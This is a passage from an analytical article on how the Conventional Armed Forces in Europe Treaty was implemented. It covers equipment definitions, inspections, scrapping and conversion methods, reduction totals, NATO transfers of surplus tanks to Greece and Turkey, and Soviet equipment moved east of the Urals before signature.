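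The Soviet Union had reassigned 500 land-based aircraft from ground to naval units and argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces, although the aircraft could still attack targets on land. The treaty's definition follows NATO's approach, but the parties settled the naval dispute in a separate political declaration. It allowed each group 430 land-based naval aircraft, with no more than 400 for any one state, in addition to the 6,800 aircraft permitted under the treaty's ceiling. This gave the Soviet Union most of the exemption it had wanted but prevented it from moving ever more aircraft to the navy.

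Another protocol let each state take up to 550 combat-capable trainers out of the count by certifying that they were unarmed. Owners of armed trainers first had to remove the weapon attachments, aiming equipment and electronic warfare systems, and disable the wiring. The Soviet Union's full allowance would have covered about a third of the 1,572 aircraft that the eastern group had to eliminate. Only Soviet-designed types such as the MiG-21U and MiG-23U were eligible. NATO's members chose not to use the procedure because they trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16, which, according to *Article XXII*, they considered too valuable to disarm.

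Whether a helicopter counted as an attack helicopter depended on guided weapons and the equipment to aim them. Some models, including the Soviet Mi-8, appear on the lists of both attack and support helicopters, and the treaty set no ceiling on support helicopters. Owners could classify each of these helicopters by its equipment, and inspectors could look inside to check. The standard Mi-24 counted as an attack helicopter, but the treaty exempted up to 100 Soviet Mi-24s equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or taking samples after chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

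### What an inspector could check on a parked vehicle

Inspectors visited only a sample of sites. The number of inspections a state had to accept depended on how many "objects of verification" it had, such as regiments, air wings and depots. Under the quotas in *Inspections and Verification*, part of the Senate committee's report on the treaty, a state with a constant 100 of these had to accept 20 inspections in the first 120 days, 10 in each of the three years of reductions, 20 during a 120-day check of the final levels, and 15 a year after that.

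An inspector could see whether a vehicle had tracks and a turret, and could measure the width of its gun barrel at the muzzle. None of this required the owner to start the engine, fire the gun or reveal how the sights worked. Weight is harder to judge by eye, but the owner had already declared it for each model of tank and heavy armament vehicle, so the inspector only had to recognise the model.

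The states exchanged photographs of each model from the front, the side and above, with a scale in half-metres. Photographs of look-alikes also had to show the interior, because inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a vehicle had room for a squad. An inspector who doubted that an MT-LB had been converted could look inside to check that the seats had been removed and racks welded in. The inspected state could keep inspectors out of buildings with doors less than two metres wide, too narrow for a tank.

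## Scrapping old equipment to meet the ceilings

The treaty defined which vehicles counted as tanks, but each state chose which of its tanks to give up. Every tank counted equally, so a state over its ceiling had good reason to destroy the ones it valued least.

Suppose a state holds 400 modern tanks that score 1.0 each and 600 old ones that score 0.4 each. Its ceiling is 700 tanks, so it must eliminate 300, which is called its reduction liability. It scraps 300 old tanks, and some years later it replaces the remaining 300 old ones with modern ones.

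| Stage | Modern tanks | Old tanks | Item count | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 640 |
| After scrapping 300 old tanks | 400 | 300 | 700 | 520 |
| After replacing the other 300 | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

Scrapping lowers the count by 30 percent but the score by only about 19 percent. Replacement then raises the score to 700, 9 percent above its original level, while the count stays at 700. The state could also have met its ceiling by scrapping 300 modern tanks, but that would have cut its score to 340.

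Under a weighted count, the state would have to scrap 480 old tanks to lower its score by 30 percent, to 448, which would leave it with 520 tanks instead of 700.

These results depend on how poor the old tanks are. If an old tank scores w, the state starts with 400 + 600w, so an all-modern force of 700 scores higher than the original only if w is below 0.5. The US Army's indices put the M60A1 at about three-quarters of the M1A1. With w at 0.75, scrapping 300 old tanks would lower the score by 26 percent, nearly as much as the 30 percent cut in the count, and the all-modern force would still score lower than the original. However, the M60A1 was far from the oldest tank in Europe in 1990.

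### How much each state had to cut

*Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), a study for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, lists each state's holdings at signature and the cuts it needed to make, using data that the parties had revised by February 1991. The table shows the eight states that had to cut the most tanks. The last two columns give totals for all five equipment categories.

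| State | Tanks held | Tanks to cut | All items to cut | Share of all items held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 20,725 | 7,575 | 19,689 | 27% |
| Germany | 7,000 | 2,834 | 10,323 | 47% |
| United States | 5,904 | 1,898 | 2,382 | 16% |
| Romania | 2,851 | 1,476 | 4,866 | 47% |
| Poland | 2,850 | 1,120 | 2,128 | 26% |
| Bulgaria | 2,145 | 670 | 1,248 | 18% |
| Hungary | 1,345 | 510 | 737 | 17% |
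| Czechoslovakia | 1,797 | 362 | 1,269 | 20% |

Germany's liability was so large because it had inherited East Germany's equipment. The Soviet liability later passed to the successor states, which were slow to agree on how to divide it.

Czechoslovakia's reduction liability was small partly because it planned to export so much equipment. The treaty did not count equipment awaiting export, and between November 1990 and February 1991 Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria sharply raised their export plans. Czechoslovakia intended to export about 5,560 items, more than four times the number it still had to cut, and Bulgaria about 1,326. The United States and others questioned whether sales on this scale were consistent with the two states' normal practices, as the exemption required.

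### What went to the scrapyard

The official totals are by category, so they give no indication of how old the equipment was. Records from individual sites do name models.

| State and site | Date | Equipment for destruction | Age of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Dąbrowa Górnicza | October 1992 | 43 T-55 tanks | 1950s |
| Hungary, Szabadszállás | March 1993 | 53 items, including 18 T-34 tanks | Second World War |
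| Hungary, Tápiószecső | During the reduction period | 14 D-1 howitzers | Second World War |
| Czech and Slovak Republics, Trenčín | September 1993 | 50 OT-64 personnel carriers | 1960s |
| Slovakia, Trenčín | November 1993 | 38 OT-62 personnel carriers | 1960s |
| Czech Republic, Nový Jičín | March 1994 | 29 tanks, at least 15 of them T-55s | 1950s |
| United States, at Buccino in Italy | January to November 1993 | 632 M-47 tanks | Early 1950s |
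| United States, at Germersheim in Germany | 1993 | 7 M-47 tanks and 4 M-44 howitzers | 1950s |

The sample is not random. Several of the eastern sites are on record because an American inspector objected to how the equipment was laid out, and none of them is in the former Soviet Union, Romania or Bulgaria. Even so, the newest design in the table dates from the 1960s, which fits what an owner in the example would do.

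The 18 Hungarian T-34s are an extreme case because none had a breech block, the part that closes the rear of the gun for firing. The Hungarian escorts produced papers showing that a factory had destroyed 86 breech blocks in July 1989, well before the treaty existed, and the American team leader accepted the explanation. Scrapping these 18 tanks, which could not fire, could therefore reduce Hungary's liability as much as scrapping 18 T-72s would have.

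The United States did not have to destroy its old tanks at Buccino, Italy. It was already meeting its limit by transferring tanks to allies, according to *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But it had hired a contractor to destroy more than 600 old tanks in Italy, and government lawyers advised the Pentagon to finish destroying them by the first deadline, in November 1993, so that nobody could question American compliance. The Pentagon paid the contractor an extra $1 million to meet that deadline, or about $1,600 a tank.

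Equipment could be expendable because of its origin as well as its age. Germany was the only NATO member that had to cut combat aircraft, and Koulik and Kokoski expected it to take all 118 from the East German inventory. In the German air force, Soviet-built aircraft of any age needed their own spare parts and training. The East German tanks included T-72s as well as older models, so fairly modern equipment is more likely to have been scrapped in Germany than in most countries. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, notes, though, that Germany sold a substantial part of its surplus or gave it to allies.

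Modern equipment was also easier to sell. Czechoslovakia's export plans included about 300 T-72s for Syria. In this case the item count led the country to part with good tanks, but they were to remain in service outside Europe.

### How to destroy a tank

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* required states to destroy equipment so that nobody could use or restore it for military purposes. A state had to present the hull, turret and main gun of each tank, but only the fuselage of each combat aircraft. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators thought these were the major parts a state had to destroy so that an item could no longer be used for its military purpose.

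Most states used cutting torches. To destroy a tank in this way, a crew had to:

1. remove the turret and the equipment that operated the weapons;
2. weld the breech block to the breech ring, which surrounds it, in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring;
3. cut the gun barrel in two no more than 100 mm from the breech ring;
4. cut through one of the trunnions, the pivots on which the gun tilts, and its mount;
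5. cut two sections out of the rim of the turret opening in the hull, each spanning at least 60 degrees;
6. cut away the parts of the hull on both sides that held the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks.

The owner could keep any part that was not on the list, including a tank's engine, radios and sights, and almost everything in an aircraft except its fuselage. A state that scrapped some tanks of a model and kept others therefore gained spare parts, which did not affect the count either.

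Poland preferred to smash its equipment, a cheap and quick method. Technicians placed each vehicle on a pad and repeatedly dropped an eight-ton wrecking ball on it from a crane. Under the protocol, they had to continue until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in one, the gun could no longer pivot, and the barrel had visibly cracked or bent. An ordinary pad broke after three or four drops, so the Poles developed a tougher material and patented it.

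The protocol also allowed states to destroy equipment with explosives or to crush a tank until its hull and turret were at least 20 percent narrower. NATO's tests with explosives gave poor results, and crushing required expensive heating of the metal, so neither method came into use.

A state could convert some vehicles to civilian use instead of destroying them. The protocol lists 14 permitted uses, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and vehicles for breaking ice or cleaning up oil spills. Only nine models were eligible: the T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64, T-72 and Leopard 1 tanks, and the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64 armoured vehicles. The T-64 and T-72 were still important Soviet tanks, so the drafters evidently expected some fairly modern tanks to be surplus too.

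A state could convert up to 5.7 percent of its permitted tanks, with a limit of 750, and up to 15 percent of its permitted armoured combat vehicles, with a limit of 3,000. States with small holdings could convert 150 of each. For the Soviet Union, which was permitted 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, the percentages come to almost exactly 750 and 3,000, so the drafters probably set the limits with the Soviet Union in mind.

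Smaller quotas applied to other uses. A state could turn up to 2.5 percent of its tanks into ground targets and fly up to 200 surplus combat aircraft as drones for its own forces to shoot down. It could put 1 percent of its permitted holdings, or eight items if that was more, on static display. Equipment lost in accidents could also count as reductions, up to 1.5 percent in each category, if the state reported the loss within seven days. Two states claimed credit for crash losses that they had reported too late.

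### Inspectors at the reduction sites

Quotas limited inspections of ordinary bases but not inspections of reductions, which the inspected state could not refuse. A state had to give at least 15 days' notice before it began a reduction. Inspectors could stay for the whole period and watch every cut, though they rarely did. *Reduction Process at Buccino, Italy*, part of the official American history of the inspections, describes the usual routine, in which one team recorded serial numbers at the start and another matched them with the wreckage at the end. At Tápiószecső, recording the numbers of the 14 howitzers took 20 minutes.

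This procedure could establish that a particular item had existed and was now scrap, but it depended on seeing the item whole. When Poland presented its 43 T-55s in October 1992, workers had already taken them apart and stacked the pieces to make transport easier and the smashing more effective. The American team leader objected that he could not tell 43 dismantled tanks from a pile of spare parts. His team recorded the numbers on the components, watched for three days and confirmed that Poland had destroyed all 43. Later that year, Poland began presenting its equipment assembled.

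Other reductions remained in doubt. GAO reports that one country claimed to have destroyed 60 tanks but properly showed inspectors the remains of only 39. Another twice gave notice too late for NATO to confirm the destruction of 20 tanks and 42 artillery pieces. In November 1993 American officials had still not decided whether to accept hundreds of such claims. There was little sign of deliberate fraud. In 110 reduction inspections, American team leaders formally recorded only four ambiguities, all concerning how the equipment was presented.

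### Costs

Destroying equipment by the treaty's methods was expensive for the poorer states. Wallner puts Germany's costs at more than 100 million marks, or roughly 10,000 for each item in its liability. GAO expected American agencies to spend more than $134 million on all treaty work, including inspections, in the first three years. Russia, Ukraine and Romania proposed cheaper ways to destroy tanks and armoured vehicles, and the other parties accepted them.

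States also had a reason to export surplus equipment, since they could sell a tank abroad but had to pay to destroy it at home. Wallner considers disarming Europe by arming other regions consistent with the treaty but morally questionable. Exports also meant that a fall in the European count could overstate how much equipment had been destroyed.

### Why the totals range from 50,000 to more than 70,000

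The reductions started slowly in the east. According to GAO, the former Warsaw Pact states had a combined liability of 35,696 items in June 1993. British government figures in Hansard (1994) show that these states had eliminated 13,283 items, including 4,409 tanks, by June 1994. That was 37 percent of the liability, with more than half of the 40-month reduction period gone.

By the November 1995 deadline, Wallner's count for all 30 parties had reached 47,424 items, about 95 percent of the total the treaty required.

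| Category | Items eliminated by November 1995 |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 18,295 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,435 |
| Artillery pieces | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 |
| Total | 47,424 |

The lowest published estimates, of about 50,000, are close to this figure. At the first review conference in May 1996, six months after the deadline, the parties announced a total of more than 58,000. They are unlikely to have eliminated another 10,600 items in those six months, because they had needed the whole of the previous year to eliminate about 12,000. The higher figure probably includes equipment that the Soviet Union had promised to destroy in separate statements, most of it east of the Urals.

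An American government fact sheet, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2008), supports this explanation. It gives a total of more than 69,000 under both the treaty and "Treaty-related commitments". Adding the Soviet pledge of about 14,500 items east of the Urals to Wallner's total gives nearly 62,000. Reductions after 1995 could account for much of the rest, since Poland, Romania and other states went on cutting equipment that their smaller armies no longer needed. Graef's total is slightly higher, at more than 70,000.

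These figures count all reductions, including weapons converted to other uses, such as a T-55 tank turned into a bulldozer, so none is strictly a count of scrapped weapons. Wallner's count begins in July 1992 and leaves out equipment that states had disposed of earlier. The Soviet Union, for example, said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items by 1991.

### Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan

Three states missed the November 1995 deadline by a clear margin or for reasons that had little to do with technique. Belarus stopped work in February 1995, saying it could not afford to go on. It wanted to sell its surplus tanks instead of paying to destroy them, and it hoped for Western money. It resumed in October, after the German foreign minister had promised help and the first technical aid had arrived, but this was too late to meet the deadline. At the end of the third year of reductions, it still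 had 548 tanks, 446 armoured combat vehicles and 88 aircraft to eliminate.

Armenia and Azerbaijan had been at war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia ended the period 65 armoured combat vehicles above its limit, while Azerbaijan was 615 above its own and had 58 artillery pieces more than the 285 it was allowed. In 1993 Russia claimed to have handed over enough equipment that Azerbaijan would have had to eliminate up to 939 armoured combat vehicles and Armenia 159, but neither state accepted those numbers. Inspectors could not safely visit the war zone to settle the dispute.

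Ukraine had a similar but smaller problem. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported in 1995 that Ukraine had nearly finished scrapping the equipment it had to, except for 271 tanks, 749 armoured vehicles and 208 artillery pieces in coastal units of the Black Sea Fleet. These counted as Ukrainian, but Russia controlled them, so Ukraine could not scrap them.

The eastern group as a whole was still below every ceiling, because other members held less than their shares. A few hundred extra vehicles made little difference to the balance between the two groups but mattered much more to the neighbours of Armenia and Azerbaijan.

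### Whether destroying old tanks changed much

A sceptic can cite the T-34s without breech blocks and the M-47s at Buccino as evidence that the treaty mainly led armies to scrap weapons they did not need. Armies across Europe were also shrinking for other reasons and would have retired some of these weapons anyway. The United States withdrew large forces from Germany without any treaty requiring it.

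The cuts were deep enough to reduce military strength even if every state gave up only its worst equipment. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 7,575 of its 20,725 tanks, or 37 percent. Suppose that all of these were old tanks worth 0.4 each and that every tank it kept was a modern one worth 1.0. Its total score would still have fallen from 16,180 to 13,150, or by 19 percent. The percentage loss would have been larger if, more realistically, some of the tanks it kept were also old. By the same calculation, Romania would have lost 30 percent of its score while cutting its tanks by 52 percent. If each old tank is worth only 0.2, the Soviet loss falls to about 10 percent, so the argument that the cuts did little harm is stronger if the scrapped tanks were nearly worthless.

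Old tanks were also useful for equipping reserve divisions. The Soviet plan for a long war relied on divisions that were not ready for combat in peacetime and would have needed equipment for the reservists who filled them. A stored T-55 is a poor match for an M1A1, but a reserve division with T-55s is much stronger than one with no tanks. Cutting a tank's hull and gun made it permanently unavailable for mobilisation.

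At least some of the equipment under the ceilings also had resale value, since Belarus wanted to sell its surplus tanks, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria planned to export thousands of items. Destroying such equipment kept it out of other wars, but when states sold their surplus instead, the reductions benefited only Europe.

From the start, every party could take the last step in the example and replace its remaining old tanks one for one. Koulik and Kokoski pointed out that NATO could also exchange personnel carriers for infantry fighting vehicles with cannon. It had close to 8,000 of these fighting vehicles and could increase that number to as many as 18,000, even while its total of armoured combat vehicles fell by 13 percent. By 2007, however, NATO's treaty members held only about 60 percent of the equipment they were entitled to. They had modernised without buying a new weapon for every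 old one, which suggests that defence budgets limited replacement more than the ceilings did.

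## Surplus NATO tanks passed to Greece, Turkey and other allies

The tanks a rich army valued least were often better than those a poorer ally was still using. NATO members therefore passed surplus equipment to one another instead of destroying it, a practice they called cascading. An ally that received newer tanks could scrap its older ones instead, so the alliance as a whole gave up its worst equipment. The United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy passed on 4,206 items, about three-quarters of them to Greece and Turkey.

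### How a transfer worked

Article VIII of the treaty allows members of the same group of states to adjust their reduction liabilities by transferring equipment among themselves. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, on the Federation of American Scientists site, explains what this meant for donors and recipients. A transfer of tanks went as follows:

1. A donor held more tanks in the area of application than its ceiling allowed.
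2. It gave some or all of the surplus to another NATO member, which lowered its own reduction liability by the same number.
3. The recipient added the tanks to its holdings. If this took it over its own ceiling, it had to eliminate the excess, and it could choose its oldest tanks for this.
4. If the recipient held fewer tanks than its ceiling allowed, it could keep the extra tanks until it had filled its unused places.

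If a recipient with H tanks and a ceiling of C accepts x more, it must eliminate H + x − C tanks, or none if the result is zero or less.

Donors had to finish their transfers within 16 months of the treaty taking effect. The parties began to apply it in July 1992, so the deadline was November 1993. After that, donors had to destroy any surplus they still held. The final deadline for eliminating equipment came two years later, so a recipient could lawfully hold both the transferred tanks and its old ones for some time.

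Suppose a donor has 300 surplus modern tanks that score 1.0 each, and the oldest tanks of its allies score 0.5.

| What happens to the 300 surplus tanks | Tanks destroyed | NATO's item count | NATO's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor scraps them | 300 modern | Falls by 300 | Falls by 300 |
| A recipient at its ceiling takes them | 300 old | Falls by 300 | Falls by 150 |
| A recipient with 300 unused places takes them | None | No change | No change |

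The first two outcomes would look the same to an inspector counting tanks, but the alliance would lose only half as much fighting power in the second. A recipient with 100 unused places would scrap 200 old tanks, and the alliance would lose 100 points. How much fighting power a transfer preserves depends on the quality of the old tanks. If the recipient is at its ceiling, the alliance would lose 240 points when the old tanks score 0.8 each, which is not much better than scrapping the modern tanks, but only 60 when they score 0.2.

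In the second outcome, the recipient also gains 150 points without increasing its tank count. For NATO as a whole, this gain only partly offsets a loss, but the recipient's neighbours face a stronger army.

NATO members did not give away their best tanks, and the committee expected the United States to pass on its less modern equipment. The former Warsaw Pact states apparently had no plans for similar transfers.

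The transfers also moved equipment from central Europe towards the edges of the alliance, where the flank limit of 4,700 active tanks applied. Norway, Greece and Turkey together received 1,949 tanks, equal to 41 percent of that limit, although part of Turkey lay outside the flank zone. The three countries were therefore unlikely to have room for all of these tanks in active units without retiring others.

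### The American transfer law

The U.S. Congress, in the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991), authorised the President to give equipment to any NATO member that belonged to the treaty. The equipment had to meet three conditions:

- It had to be a battle tank, an armoured combat vehicle or an artillery piece.
- The Defense Department had to have held it in the area of application on the day the treaty was signed.
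- The President had to determine that American forces in the area did not need it.

The first condition left out aircraft and helicopters, but the United States had no surplus of either. It held 334 combat aircraft against a ceiling of 784, and 341 attack helicopters against a ceiling of 518. The second condition barred the President from using this law to ship tanks from Texas to Greece.

Recipients could receive the equipment free of charge. NATO or its members could inspect, repair and transport it to keep the direct costs off the American budget. The law treated each gift as a sale under the Arms Export Control Act, which limits a recipient's freedom to pass equipment on to third countries. The President had to notify Congress at least 15 days before a transfer and report every February on the previous year's transfers. The authority expired 40 months after the treaty entered into force.

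Under the law, the programme was meant to strengthen NATO's forces, make their equipment more standardised and better able to work together, and share the burden of defence better within the alliance. Donors also avoided the cost of destroying their surplus. Standardisation helps because allies with the same tank can share spare parts, ammunition and training. The benefit to burden sharing is less clear. Greece and Turkey could field better forces without buying new tanks, but they had to pay to run the ones they received. The executive branch had asked for authority to provide follow-on support for the transferred equipment, but the House dropped it from the bill after some members raised concerns.

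The case for the law also relied on a forecast that proved wrong. In the Congressional Record's *House Debate on Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991), Representative Dante Fascell, who brought the bill to the floor, told members that the United States would account for only 30 percent of the transfers and its allies for the other 70 percent. In the end, the United States supplied two-thirds of all items and 81 percent of the tanks.

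Congress knew that Greece and Turkey, two of the likely recipients, were rivals. It required the President to ensure that American transfers, taken together with those of other allies, were "of such valuations" that they maintained the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean. The President therefore had to consider the equipment's value as well as the number of items.

### What each country gave and received

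The official American history of the inspections, on the Federation of American Scientists site, gives the final distribution from a Pentagon report of August 1994. The history does not name the models, but governments named many of them when they reported their 1992 arms transfers to a new United Nations register. SIPRI's *Arms Watch* reproduces these reports and compares them with the institute's own records. The last column below lists the models that governments or SIPRI recorded for 1992, so it may not cover every item in a row.

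| Donor | Recipient | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Models recorded for 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Turkey | 932 | 250 | 72 | M60A1 and M60A3 tanks, M113A2 carriers, M110 howitzers |
| United States | Greece | 671 | 150 | 84 | M60A1 and M60A3 tanks, M113 carriers, M110A2 howitzers |
| United States | Spain | 311 | 100 | 24 | M60 tanks |
| United States | Portugal | 80 | 0 | 0 | None named |
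| United States | Norway | 0 | 136 | 0 | None named |
| Germany | Turkey | 85 | 187 | 131 | Leopard 1A3 tanks |
| Germany | Denmark | 110 | 0 | 0 | Leopard 1 tanks |
| Germany | Norway | 92 | 0 | 0 | Leopard 1 tanks |
| Germany | Greece | 0 | 200 | 0 | None clearly linked |
| Germany | Portugal | 0 | 50 | 0 | None named |
| Netherlands | Greece | 169 | 0 | 171 | Leopard 1V tanks, M30 mortars |
| Netherlands | Portugal | 0 | 104 | 0 | YP-408 wheeled carriers |
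| Italy | Turkey | 0 | 97 | 0 | None named |
| **All donors** | | **2,450** | **1,274** | **482** | |

Lussier's example of an armoured division had 300 tanks, so 2,450 tanks would equip about eight such divisions. With the scores from the example above, NATO would have lost 2,450 points if it had destroyed them all. It would have lost 1,225 if it had passed them to recipients that were all at their ceilings, and less if any recipients had unused places.

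The artillery column combines very different weapons. The 171 Dutch pieces were all 4.2-inch (about 107 mm) M30 mortars, just above the treaty's 100 mm threshold. The M110 is a 203 mm self-propelled howitzer. Greece received both, and each mortar counted as much toward the country's artillery ceiling as each howitzer.

The tanks differed much less. For 1992, Greece reported receiving 214 M60A1s and 133 M60A3s from the United States, while Turkey reported 25 M60A1s and 391 M60A3s. By the US Army's indices, in which the M60A3 scores 11 percent higher than the M60A1, the average American tank delivered to Turkey was about 6 percent better than the average one delivered to Greece.

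Some German equipment added firepower but worked against standardisation, because it brought Soviet designs into NATO armies. Germany reported sending 105 BTR-60 carriers to Turkey in 1992. According to Greek City Times, Greece received 501 former East German BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles in 1994 and later sold 101 of them to Egypt. The 501 BMP-1s are more than twice the number of German vehicles in the table for Greece, so most of them must have come outside the programme.

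### Why some of the figures disagree

The official history says the final distribution differed only slightly from the original plan, which is true of the tanks but not of the artillery.

| Category | Plan of October 1991 | Final total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 2,578 | 2,450 | −5% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,114 | 1,274 | +14% |
| Artillery pieces | 180 | 482 | +168% |

The planned 180 artillery pieces match the final American contribution. The other 302 pieces came from Germany and the Netherlands, which most likely added their guns and mortars after the plan of October 1991.

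The United States also gave away more than the treaty required it to shed. Its reduction liability was 1,898 tanks, 375 armoured combat vehicles and 109 artillery pieces, but it transferred 1,994 tanks, 636 vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. Even without the old M-47s it destroyed at Buccino, the transfers would have taken it from 5,904 tanks to 3,910, which is 96 below its ceiling of 4,006. The law allowed it to transfer equipment that American forces in Europe no longer needed, whether or not that equipment exceeded a ceiling. Those forces were shrinking, so they needed fewer tanks than the treaty allowed them.

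Readers of the register can easily count some tanks twice. The United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece in 1992, and its return for 1993 lists 671 (United Nations, 1994). These add up to 1,163, but the final table shows only 671. American officials seem to have entered cumulative figures for Greece, Spain and Portugal in 1993, because those figures equal the totals for the whole programme. For Turkey they seem to have entered only the year's deliveries, because 577 tanks in 1992 and 356 in 1993 add up to 933, one more than the final total.

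Donors and recipients also disagreed about when a delivery took place. Greece reported receiving 347 American tanks in 1992, while the United States reported sending 492. SIPRI notes that shipments around the end of a year can appear in one country's report but not the other's.

### Whether the programme armed two rivals

Greece and Turkey had been in dispute over the Aegean Sea for decades, and by 1993 the war in Yugoslavia had raised fears of a wider Balkan conflict. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993) reported that NATO was giving both countries large numbers of heavy weapons. It cited figures from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a research group in London and Washington. Greece had 1,879 tanks and received 916 more, an increase of almost 49 percent, while Turkey had 3,928 and received 1,057 more, an increase of nearly 27 percent. BASIC warned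 that fighting in Yugoslavia might spread to neighbouring countries and that NATO might be adding to the danger. Critics also pointed out that Western governments had promised after the Gulf War not to send arms to areas of tension.

The British government gave lower figures for tanks three months later. The table compares them with BASIC's and with the final totals.

| Source and date | Greece: tanks | Greece: armoured vehicles | Greece: artillery | Turkey: tanks | Turkey: armoured vehicles | Turkey: artillery |
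|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC, July 1993 | 916 | – | – | 1,057 | – | – |
| British government, October 1993 | 843 | 150 | 255 | 837 | 550 | 72 |
| Final total, August 1994 | 840 | 350 | 255 | 1,017 | 534 | 203 |

BASIC's figures are higher than the final totals for both countries, so it may have included tanks from other aid programmes. Turkey, for example, listed 25 M60A1s for 1992 as aid to NATO's southern region, not under the equipment harmonisation programme. The difference is small, and the final totals still amount to 45 percent of the tanks Greece had at the start and 26 percent of Turkey's.

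These percentages measure tanks received rather than growth in either army. Baroness Chalker said in a written answer in October 1993 that the recipients had to fit the transfers within the treaty's limits (Hansard, 1993). Block reported an allegation that Greece and Turkey were apparently failing to destroy their old weapons as the new ones arrived. If that had continued, both armies would have grown by the full number of tanks they received.

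The charge was made in July 1993, too early to settle the question. The recipients still had more than two years to finish their reductions, and donors were hurrying to deliver before their own deadline that November, so a temporary build-up was likely even if everyone intended to comply. Greece had also reported to the United Nations that the Dutch Leopards and mortars and the American M110 howitzers it received in 1992 would replace equal numbers of older weapons, which it would destroy.

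By November 1995 every NATO member had met its reduction goals, according to the official American history. The history gives no separate totals for Greece and Turkey, but the rule for recipients allows a rough estimate. If Greece's ceiling was no higher than the 1,879 tanks it started with, it must have eliminated at least 840 to make room for those it received. The same reasoning would give at least 1,017 for Turkey, but that estimate is less certain because the treaty did not count equipment in south-eastern Turkey, and BASIC's starting figure may have included tanks there.

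The critics had a point about quality, even if every old tank was scrapped on time. Suppose all of Greece's original tanks scored 0.5 and the 840 new ones scored 1.0. Replacing 840 old tanks one for one would have raised the total score from about 940 to 1,360, or 45 percent, while the count stayed at 1,879. If the old tanks scored 0.75 instead, the increase would have been about 15 percent. This effect was intended, since a NATO source quoted by Block said when the programme began that it would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability".

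The transfers did not clearly favour either rival. Turkey received more tanks, but the Greek army gained more relative to its size. Greece had started with less than half of Turkey's number and received 83 percent as many as Turkey did. This distribution may have been compatible with the balance Congress wanted to preserve, but it could not reassure people who feared that both armies might enter a Balkan war.

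The British defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, told BASIC that events in Yugoslavia gave no reason to change the programme. In a written answer in Hansard, Baroness Chalker said that NATO had no military aid programme of its own for Greece and Turkey, that individual allies had made the offers, and that Britain was not taking part. Britain gave no tanks, but according to Block it did contribute to the NATO fund that paid to transport them.

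### The Greek Leopards offered to Cyprus

More than 30 years later, Greece tried to pass on some of its own old tanks. In the spring of 2026, To Vima reported that Greece and Cyprus were close to an agreement on Leopard 1A5 tanks. Cyprus wanted to replace its 82 Russian-made T-80s, for which it had trouble finding spare parts. Portal Obronny's *Pancerny wybór Cypru* put the offer at between 75 and 90 tanks.

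Some of Greece's Leopards came from cascading, but probably not most of them. According to Portal Obronny, Greece has about 500 Leopard 1A5s and obtained most of its fleet from German reserves and the Dutch army. The cascading programme's final table lists 169 Dutch tanks for Greece and no German ones, so cascading can account for at most about a third of the fleet. The reports do not identify which tanks Greece offered to Cyprus.

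The deal fell through after Cypriot officers inspected the tanks in Greece and concluded that they could not meet the National Guard's requirements even as a stopgap, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus rejects Greek Leopard tanks in favour of Israel’s Merkava* (2026). Portal Obronny says that many Greek Leopards are in storage, that mechanics commonly take parts from some to keep others running, and that Greece probably offered the ones in the worst condition. Cyprus would prefer Israel's Merkava, but talks with Israel have not progressed because the Israeli army needs the tanks.

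## Soviet equipment moved east of the Urals before signature

The Soviet Union avoided scrapping far more tanks by moving them east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not count them, than NATO members did by giving surplus ones to allies. By its own account, it moved 57,300 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces there between January 1989 and the treaty's signing on 19 November 1990. That was more than the roughly 45,000 items in those three categories that all the treaty's parties together had eliminated by November 1995.

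### How the move lowered the reduction liability

A state's reduction liability depended on what it held in the area of application on two dates. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the calculation used its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. If it held S items at signature and E at entry into force, and its ceiling was C:

Reduction liability = max(S, E) − C

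Moving a tank out of the area before signature removed it from both S and E, which lowered the liability by one. If the tank left even a week after signature, it still counted in S, and its owner still had to destroy a tank.

Take again the state with 400 modern tanks that score 1.0 each, 600 old ones that score 0.4, and a ceiling of 700.

| What the state does with 300 old tanks | Tanks left in the area | Tanks it must destroy | Score in the area | Score of all its tanks |
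|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them until signature, then scraps them | 700 | 300 | 520 | 520 |
| Moves them out before signature | 700 | 0 | 520 | 640 |

Inspectors in the area would find the same 700 tanks in both cases. In the second case, the state still has all its fighting power but cannot use some of it quickly in Europe.

The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area in July 1988 and a permitted level of 13,150, so it would have had to eliminate 28,430. At signature it declared 20,725, which reduced the number it had to eliminate to 7,575. The 16,400 tanks moved east of the Urals account for most of the difference.

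American officials had told the Senate committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 items. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that by October 1990 officials expected only about half as many. The final requirement was about 23,000.

The move also reduced the number of inspections, because the Soviet Union now declared fewer regiments, depots and other sites. The newspaper reported that American officials had expected more than 1,900 such sites, but the committee's report puts the actual number at about 900. At the treaty's initial rate of 20 percent, that meant about 180 inspections instead of more than 380.

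### What went east and why

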